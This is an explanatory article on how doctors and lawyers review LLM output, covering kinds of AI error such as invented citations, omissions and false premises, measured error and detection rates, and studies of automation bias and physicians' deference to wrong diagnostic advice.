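# Human review of AI output in medicine and law: what it catches, what it costs in time, and why reviewers miss errors

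## What does it mean for a person to review an AI's output?

Human review of AI output means that a professional checks what an AI system produces and corrects or rejects it where it is wrong. Hospitals, clinics and law firms rely on this check when they use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and drafting tools, for work in which a mistake can harm a patient or client.

For example, a patient writes to her doctor through the hospital's portal that her blood pressure at home is 150 over 95, and asks whether she should do anything. By the time the doctor opens the message, an LLM has drafted a reply with thanks for the reading, a note that it is somewhat high, and advice to keep taking amlodipine, a blood pressure tablet, every morning. The doctor can send the draft, edit it, or discard it and write a new one.

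This case is a vignette, a written and usually fictitious case that researchers use to test professional judgement, but clinicians do use this set-up. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, an electronic health record system, often with GPT-4. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "final filter".

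In this case, the draft contains an error for the reviewer to catch. The doctor stopped the amlodipine last week because it made the patient's ankles swell. She recorded this in her visit note, but the medication list has not been updated, and the model received only the list. This gap is also realistic, since the drafting model in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* had access to medications but not to clinic notes.

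### Why fluent text can be false

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from patterns in its training data. Prediction alone doesn't check the text against the facts. The likely continuation is usually true when the training data contain a lot about a subject, but when they contain little, the model still produces something of the right form. For example, a model asked for the year of an obscure court decision may give a realistic-sounding year that could be wrong (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucination-Free?*). Fluent output that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination.

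Many professional tools now search a database and give the LLM the documents they find before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This helps, but the search can return the wrong document, and the model can misstate what the right one says. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case in which someone else wrote the opinion.

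*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes LLM text as often indistinguishable from an expert's. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the style and has to check the content itself.

### Four kinds of error and what each takes to find

The best-known kind of error is invention. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. Lawyers can catch this by looking up the citation, and *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". Inventions in medical notes are harder to check because there is no database of what happened in a consulting room. *Beyond human ears* lists notes that document examinations nobody performed. *Clinician and simulated patient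 perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation run in Dubai in March 2025, in which a psychiatrist saw a patient's affect recorded as "euphoric" when it was not. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs to remember the visit or have a recording of it.

A false description of a real case takes longer to catch than an invented case. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court held. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. The case exists and the summary sounds reasonable, but the opinion does not support it. A database lookup won't catch this kind of error, so the reviewer has to open the source, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Magesh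 and colleagues therefore consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

Clinical notes can contain a similar error, in which real information from the visit is put in the wrong place. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that a spouse's anxiety medication appeared in the patient's own note, and that electrocardiogram results appeared under an echocardiogram heading. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient described an oncology history.

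An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so the reviewer has to know what the text should contain. One draft in the study by Taylor and colleagues left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. In law, Lexis+ AI recited a Missouri statute against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State* without mentioning that the court struck down the statute in that case. Software can help a little by flagging gaps, as the scribe in Bokhari and colleagues' simulation did when it marked parts of the psychiatric assessment as "not done".

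The amlodipine draft has a different kind of error, a wrong premise followed by sound reasoning. The advice is sensible given the medication list, so rereading the draft will not expose the error. The doctor has to check the starting facts against something the model did not have, in this case her own note.

In legal research, the false premise often comes from the user. For one test question in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) asked how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes this as the most worrying, and probably the most likely, outcome for people who represent themselves.

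It is unclear how often AI tools make errors when a question rests on a false premise. Magesh and colleagues found that commercial tools were most accurate on such questions. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with keyword search on questions written by a legal expert. They found an unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR, compared with 16% for general research questions, but the test included only 26 false-premise questions.

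### How often the tools are wrong

The clinical figures come mostly from ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. In July and August 2024, Taylor and colleagues had physicians at UC Davis Health rate 356 notes that a vendor's scribe had drafted from the physicians' own visits. Omissions appeared in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included content in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the notes, the physicians saw an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers, and the figures count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes, found omissions in the output of all six.

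Some reported error rates are much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes, which found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. The evaluators judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. Part of the gap comes from counting errors per sentence rather than per note. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Definitions also differ. *Beyond human ears* points out that some studies count only factual fabrications, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

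Several recent tests of AI on legal work measure different things. Das and colleagues tested research set-ups that combine a search method with an LLM. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products on yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) had lawyers and law librarians grade answers to research questions from law firms. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested models on exam essays, which is a different task from using a research tool.

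| System | Task | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search (Das and colleagues) | Questions on the GDPR and a national civil code | Published August 2026 | Unsupported claim in 20.1% of GDPR answers and 8.3% of civil code answers |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worst set-up (Das and colleagues) | Questions on the GDPR | Published August 2026 | Unsupported claim in 48.3% of answers |
| Westlaw AI (Afane and colleagues) | 1,647 yes/no questions on state law | Published March 2026 | 58% correct |
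| Lexis+ AI (Afane and colleagues) | The same questions | Published March 2026 | 64% correct |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (Vals AI) | 200 US research questions | July 2025 | Accuracy scores of 78–81% |
| ChatGPT (Vals AI) | The same questions | July 2025 | Accuracy score of 80% |
| o3 without examples in the prompt (*Expert Evaluation*) | Japanese bar exam essays | Published April 2026 | 34.7% of references to laws and precedents wrong |

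The scores for Westlaw and Lexis look poor, given that answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key, so its typical error was an omission. But the key, which attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled over six months, was also missing provisions. When Afane and colleagues corrected for this, the accuracy of their own tool rose from 83% to 92%. They did not correct the scores of the commercial products, whose true accuracy may therefore be higher.

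Lawyers working without generative AI also made mistakes in the Vals AI test, getting a weighted score of 69%, against 74–78% for the AI products. Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant, and it let vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform in general.

In tests run between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in over a sixth of answers from Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and in a third of those from Westlaw's tool. These results still circulate widely, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the vendors have since released newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The newer products have not ended the problem. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cites *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which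 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

A reviewer may be looking for a single bad claim among many. In the figures from Das and colleagues, GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained about 18 separate claims on average, and half of the faulty answers had exactly one bad claim.

### When the check takes place

Under the inbox arrangement, nothing reaches the patient until the doctor presses send. This is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense, in which a person must check and approve an output before it takes effect. The reviewer's reading time adds to latency, the delay between a user's message and the reply.

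In monitoring, by contrast, a nurse might follow several live chats between patients and a chatbot, with the power to take over any of them. The replies go out without her approval, so an error reaches the patient unless she intervenes in time.

A person can also check afterwards, by reading a sample of last week's notes or conversations. For conversations, this is called asynchronous oversight. It happens too late to stop a bad reply, but a clinic can still call the patient back and fix whatever caused the error. These arrangements are easy to combine. Providers in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submission, and they also audited some of their own notes at random. Any of these checks can use escalation, which means sending a person only selected outputs, usually those that seem risky or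 uncertain.

People use "human in the loop" loosely for all of this, but the timing of the review matters for safety. A reviewer who spots the amlodipine error before sending prevents the harm, while one who spots it a week later can only limit it.

### Names for what goes wrong

If the doctor sends the amlodipine draft unchanged, she has accepted AI output that is wrong, which is called overreliance. The term applies whatever the cause, so a colleague covering her inbox who sent the draft without knowing about the swollen ankles would also have overrelied.

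Automation bias is a narrower term for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The doctor would show it if she remembered stopping the tablet but decided from the draft that her memory must be wrong. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants. She would show it if she skimmed the draft without opening the visit note because the last forty drafts were fine, and so never noticed any conflict. AHRQ links complacency especially to highly reliable systems. The two overlap in practice, and an observer who sees only the sent message cannot tell them apart.

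Another pair of terms, errors of commission and errors of omission, describes the reviewer's mistake. Telling the patient to continue the amlodipine is an error of commission, since the doctor acts on the AI's wrong statement. If the draft also lacks any question about chest pain or headache and she does not notice, that is an error of omission. Some researchers use the same terms for the AI's mistakes. For example, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that the scribe made 36 commission and 10 omission errors among 2,160 data points in simulated medication histories.

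### How many errors get through

The errors that remain after review are the residual error. It depends on how often the AI is wrong and on the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects:

$$\text{residual error} = \text{AI error rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

The term in brackets is the miss rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors. She corrects 20 of the 50 wrong drafts and the other 30 go out, a residual error of 3%. If a better model halved the error rate and she still caught 40%, 15 wrong drafts would go out. If the better drafts made her less watchful and she caught only 20%, 20 would go out.

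A single detection rate also doesn't show whether a reviewer catches some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong drafts contain inventions, of which she catches 16, and the other 30 contain omissions or false premises, of which she catches 4. Her overall rate is still 40%, but 26 of the 30 errors she misses are omissions or false premises, so the remaining errors are on average harder to find than the ones the AI produced.

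The formula leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce. She may change a dose that was right or delete a warning that the patient needed. If she spoils 1% of the 950 correct drafts, that adds 9 or 10 wrong messages to the 30 she missed, so about 40 go out. Review still helps, since 50 would have gone out without it, but it reduces the number of wrong messages by about 10, even though she caught 20.

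## How many errors do clinicians catch in AI-drafted messages and notes?

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know where the errors are before the reviewer starts. They can plant errors in the drafts or audit the drafts separately, then check which errors survive the review. Few studies of clinical drafting do either. Pilots of ambient scribes mostly measure documentation time and burden. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainees' use of scribes, points out that these outcomes do not show whether clinicians catch errors, or even whether they review the drafts. The error rates from UC Davis Health count only the errors physicians noticed, so they cannot give a detection rate either.

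### Replies to patients

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to review and edit the replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

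- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a generic reply about stomach viruses, when the child in question had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each of the four errors sufficiently. Only one physician corrected all four.

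Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. This is a problem for hospitals that track how much clinicians edit, because a physician who softens the greeting but leaves the wrong advice in place would appear to be reviewing actively. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, the amount of text that changes between draft and sent message, as a common measure in this field.

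After the task, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. These ratings are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a physician who missed the errors had no reason to give a lower rating, so satisfaction surveys are weak evidence of how safe the reviewed messages are.

The ketoacidosis result is perhaps the most worrying, because only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged it even though the signs were in the message in front of them. In the amlodipine example, by contrast, the doctor has to open her own visit note to find the error.

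The study's evidence is limited because it included only 20 physicians, all from one hospital system. If 5 of 20 catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 11% to 47%, which is too wide to rank the four errors by difficulty. The study is still fairly good evidence that detection was low, because even for an error that 7 of 20 caught, the interval ends at 57%.

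The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Physicians may have missed more errors than they would in practice because the patients were fictitious, so they had no memory of them and no one could be harmed. But they may have missed fewer because reviewing drafts was their only task and 22% of the drafts contained an error. Serious errors are probably rarer in practice, and Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians become less vigilant when most drafts are fine.

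Physicians in live pilots also rely on the drafts much less. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians used 12% of 21,323 GPT-4 drafts, and another in which the average was 20%. In a third pilot, also with GPT-4, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Fewer bad drafts therefore reach patients than the simulation alone suggests. But clinicians also discard drafts because the tone is wrong or the content is irrelevant, and a low rate of use doesn't show how well they check the drafts they keep.

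A 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, shows how a draft shapes the reply a physician sends. Six radiation oncologists answered 100 simulated messages from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They judged 58.3% of GPT-4's replies acceptable to send unedited. They also judged that, if sent unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. The usual reason was that the reply did not urgently tell the patient to seek care, which suggests that the blood clot and ketoacidosis errors in the later simulation were realistic.

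If 7.1% of drafts were risky and physicians missed two thirds of them, about 4.7% of all drafts would still be risky after review. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies covered different specialties and used different standards for an error. The oncology study provides no detection rate, because the same oncologists edited the replies and judged the risks.

After editing, the replies were closer to GPT-4's drafts in length and content than to the replies the oncologists had written themselves. Hu and colleagues add that the drafts contained more educational content and fewer direct instructions than the oncologists' own replies. Some of the extra educational content was probably useful, and the oncologists often kept it. But a physician who would have written "go to the emergency department" without a draft may not notice that the draft omits it.

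### Discharge notes

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) found much better detection, though for a single error. The researchers tested Y-KNOT-EDN, a drafting tool that runs on an adapted version of Meta's Llama3-8B, at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited the tool's drafts for the same cases in random order.

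The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one hallucination, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

This error was easier to catch than a missed case of ketoacidosis because a physician who knows the case can recognise that the splinting did not happen. To catch the ketoacidosis error, the physician first has to make the diagnosis. The physicians in Seoul had also written their own note on each case earlier in the experiment, so they had a recent account of the visit to compare with the draft. A physician who reviews a note straight after seeing the patient has a similar advantage, but one who reviews it days later may not. Five of six physicians catching one error is too little data to estimate a general catch rate.

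The study provides much less evidence about omissions, because Song and colleagues did not check whether the physicians added the missing items to the drafts. Instead, they checked the notes the physicians had written themselves and found that 21 of 36 left out the same item. They conclude that the missing items were of low importance. This may be right, but physicians also forget things that matter, and the comparison can't show which explanation is correct.

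Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes on a five-point scale without knowing which were which. They gave the unedited drafts 4.45 for correctness and the edited notes 4.38, and rated the drafts slightly more complete. Both the drafts and the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten notes. The differences between drafts and edited notes were tiny, and they were not statistically significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first viewing of a case. The physicians' edits mainly made the notes shorter. As in the oncology study, the edited text stayed closer to the draft than to what most of the physicians had written on their own.

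### Summaries and scribe notes

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest side-by-side comparison of omissions and false statements. Three clinicians reviewed summaries that Llama-3.3-70B had written from consultation transcripts and hospital records. They compared each summary with the full source text, highlighted important content that the summary lacked, and edited the summary. They did 38 of the 75 reviews without any software flags.

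In these unaided reviews, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions on average and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained hallucinations. These rates are higher than those in the simulation with patient messages, but the clinicians had been asked to look for missing content and took about 11 minutes per review. They had also co-written the paper, so they knew the subject well.

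The average for omissions combines very different results from the three clinicians, who found 70%, 63% and 20%. Part of the variation may come from disagreement about what belongs in a summary. GPT-5 produced the list of true omissions, and only 15% of the sentences that the clinicians highlighted were on it. Two clinicians who independently labelled a sample of documents did not fully agree with each other either. The figure for hallucinations also has a weakness, because a clinician can rewrite a false sentence for style without noticing that it is false. One of the three said they rewrote most summaries from scratch.

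Clinicians may also find an omission without fixing it. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 relabel the edited summaries and found that the omission rate had fallen by only about 12 percentage points. Clinicians may have decided that some highlighted items weren't worth adding, so the remaining omissions weren't necessarily dangerous.

Ambient scribe notes are the most common clinical use of these tools, but they have the least evidence on error detection. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, in which 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A clinician who has just finished the call should be able to spot this error, which resembles the invented splint. But the study counted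 errors in drafts and did not test how many of them clinicians remove.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports an older finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is unclear how far this applies to LLM scribes, because speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes the sentence nonsensical, while an LLM can produce a well-formed sentence about something that never happened. LLM scribes still make some wrong-word errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists describe a draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", or plant care.

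### Radiology reports

Radiologists have long proofread each other's reports. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it by planting errors, such as "left" for "right" or a measurement in the wrong unit, in real emergency reports from a Chinese hospital. Twelve radiologists, in two groups, read 100 reports containing 64 errors. The residents in one group caught 51.6% of the errors, and those in the other caught 53.1%. The attending and senior radiologists caught between 68.8% and 93.8%.

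*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors in 200 reports, while attendings and residents caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which human readers found 33–69% of factual errors in head CT reports. Differences in the mix of errors probably explain some of the variation across these studies.

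These tests show how well people find errors when they are looking for them, which is different from signing off a draft at the end of a shift. In *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists annotated reports for a benchmark. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If each group averaged the middle of its range, those counts equal about 87%, 77% and 70% of the number planted. The radiologists logged only 3 errors in 32 readings of clean reports.

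The *RadMatch* researchers intended every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. In routine work, a reviewer might notice such an error and leave it in. This would count as a miss in a study based only on the final text.

The table shows the measured rates, with omissions and false statements apart where the study allows it.

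| Task and reviewers | Omissions caught | False statements caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients, 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues, 2025) | 25–35% per error | 25–35% per error | About 33% |
| Emergency discharge notes, 6 physicians (Song and colleagues, 2025) | Not measured | 5 of 6 physicians, one error | Not measured |
| Medical summaries, 3 clinicians without software flags (Bedi and colleagues, 2026) | 50% | 47% removed or rewritten | Not reported |
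| Emergency radiology reports, residents (Shen and colleagues, 2026) | 25% and 50% of critical omissions | Not shown separately | 52% and 53% |
| Emergency radiology reports, attending and senior radiologists (Shen and colleagues, 2026) | Not shown separately | Not shown separately | 69–94% |
| Radiology reports, attendings and residents (Gertz and colleagues) | Not shown separately | Not shown separately | 80% |
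| Radiology reports, senior radiologists (Gertz and colleagues) | Not shown separately | Not shown separately | 89% |

The radiology rows are probably a poor guide to AI drafts. The planted errors were slips people make when typing or dictating, and many contradict another part of the same report.

### Which errors clinicians catch and which they miss

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, as *For the record* suggests. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias makes them even harder to catch, but does not test this.

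The measurements give only limited support to the view that omissions are harder to catch than errors. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Clinicians in the *CARE* study also caught both at about the same rate. The main exception is the study of residents by Shen and colleagues, in which one group caught only a quarter of critical omissions.

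However, reviewers in all three tests had access to the missing information. The physicians had the patient's message, the clinicians had the source text, and the radiologists could compare two sections of the same report. In one example, the findings included thickened tissue in the sinuses, but the study was described as normal in the impression at the end. A physician who reviews a scribe note often has only the note and their memory of the visit. Omissions may well be harder to catch in scribe notes, but none of these studies measured that.

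Clinicians also omit facts when they write notes without AI, so an item missing from a reviewed draft might have been missing anyway. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. By their strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Reviewed AI drafts should therefore be compared with notes that clinicians write on their own.

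Whether clinicians catch an error seems to depend more on what they have to do to see it than on whether it is an omission or a false statement. They do fairly well when a draft describes a concrete event they know did not happen, such as the splint. Experienced radiologists also do well at finding contradictions within a report when that is their task. Clinicians do badly when a reply reads sensibly and they have to work out for themselves that the patient needs urgent care. They also miss details that look almost right. At least 13 of 20 physicians left the typo in the medication name.

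None of these studies planted an error like the one in the amlodipine draft, where the advice follows correctly from an outdated record. No one has measured how often clinicians catch this kind of error, and we can't infer it from a high detection rate for planted typos or invented procedures.

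## Do doctors resist wrong diagnostic advice from an AI?

A physician who asks an AI for a diagnosis usually can't check the answer the way she can check a draft, by comparing it with the patient's message, a transcript or her memory of the visit. Nobody knows the diagnosis yet, so she has to form her own view of the case and weigh it against the AI's.

Suppose a patient has a cough and sharp chest pain. The physician suspects a blood clot in the lung, but the AI suggests pneumonia and lists the findings that fit. She knows that at least one diagnosis is probably wrong, but reading the list closely won't tell her which, because every finding on it may be accurate.

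A doctor can err by giving up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, or by keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI's is correct. A study that only counts how often doctors follow the AI can't distinguish good judgement from deference.

### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half were offered unaltered recommendations.

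Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participants' top diagnosis alone, the raw gap was 14.4 points and the adjusted gap was 18.3. Both raw gaps fall within the confidence intervals for the adjusted gaps, so both sets of figures support the same conclusion.

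According to the trial's entry on MedPath, the top-diagnosis score gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a clinically reasonable alternative, and none for an incorrect one. Some of the drop in that score could therefore come from physicians who gave a reasonable alternative instead of the best diagnosis, so the drop does not mean that 18% more diagnoses were wrong.

However, the averages probably understate the effect of the wrong advice, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted drop on the other three would be about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

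The trial provides little evidence about the value of the training, since every participant had taken the course. Bad advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

A more serious limitation is that the trial had no group working without AI. The comparison group received correct advice for all six cases, which may have raised its scores. A physician in the other group who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have gone without correct advice in three cases, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

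The help physicians lost by not getting correct advice could be large. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier trial by Qazi's group in which AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. That gain is close to the estimated 28-point drop on the flawed cases, so the physicians who saw wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have with no advice. The comparison is loose because it spans two trials, but it shows why the 14 points can't all be attributed to physicians abandoning correct diagnoses.

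### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the result. A referral letter with "pneumonia" at the top could also lead the physician in the chest pain example away from diagnosing the clot.

A study could separate the two explanations by giving another group of physicians the same wrong recommendations but naming a human consultant as the source. If their scores fell as much as with advice labelled as AI, the cause would be misleading information in general. If scores fell more under the AI label, that would be evidence of a bias specific to automation. A further group with no advice would show how much of the gap comes from the harm done by wrong advice and how much from the lack of helpful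 advice.

The reason a physician accepted the wrong diagnosis matters for prevention, even though it makes no difference to the patient. Teaching physicians to be more sceptical of AI can only reduce the part of the effect that depends on the advice coming from an AI. Qazi's group has since tested a different remedy, a behavioural nudge, in 72 physicians.

A Spanish simulation included one of the comparisons that this trial lacked. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed each conversation and produced diagnoses, which the physicians saw in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the diagnoses were hidden, so the researchers could count how often physicians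 made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Much of the apparent deference was therefore probably coincidence, because a case that misleads the AI can mislead a physician too. After adjustment, showing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching by 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, so the result is compatible with either no harm or substantial harm. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

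### Adoption and resistance

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what physicians thought before they saw the AI's advice, which researchers need to know to tell whether the advice changed their minds. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and links its answers to the passages it used. In the study with physicians, CORA wrote its answers with Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

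Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 answers. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues use two measures of how well physicians handled disagreement with the AI:

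- Adoption of correct advice is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. The rate was 64.3%, or 110 of 171.
- Resistance to incorrect advice is the share of cases in which the physician kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. The rate was 64.6%, or 31 of 48.

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. A physician who always followed the AI would have perfect adoption and no resistance, while one who ignored it would have the reverse. The published counts imply this breakdown of all 736 decisions:

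| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians used some judgment about when to follow the AI. They switched to its answer in 64% of the cases where this would correct a mistake, and gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If they had changed their minds at random, the two rates would have been about the same.

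But when the AI and the physician were both wrong, nobody found the right answer. For 6 of the 23 overturned answers, the AI had agreed with the physician's correct choice. Wrong advice can't explain those six, but a confusing source or second thoughts might.

The rise in accuracy is also limited as evidence. Every physician saw each question twice, and some would have corrected themselves on a second look without help. The researchers used only questions for which CORA rated the material it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. A clinic's questions would include many that CORA's sources cover poorly.

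Other studies show that resistance varies widely with the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

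In the 2026 pilot *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they reported lower trust in them on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement.

In a nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors appeared to resist wrong AI advice almost perfectly. Kidney specialists and other physicians answered difficult open-ended cases, and those in the AI group could revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5. Only 1 of 69 initially correct responses became incorrect after a wrong suggestion.

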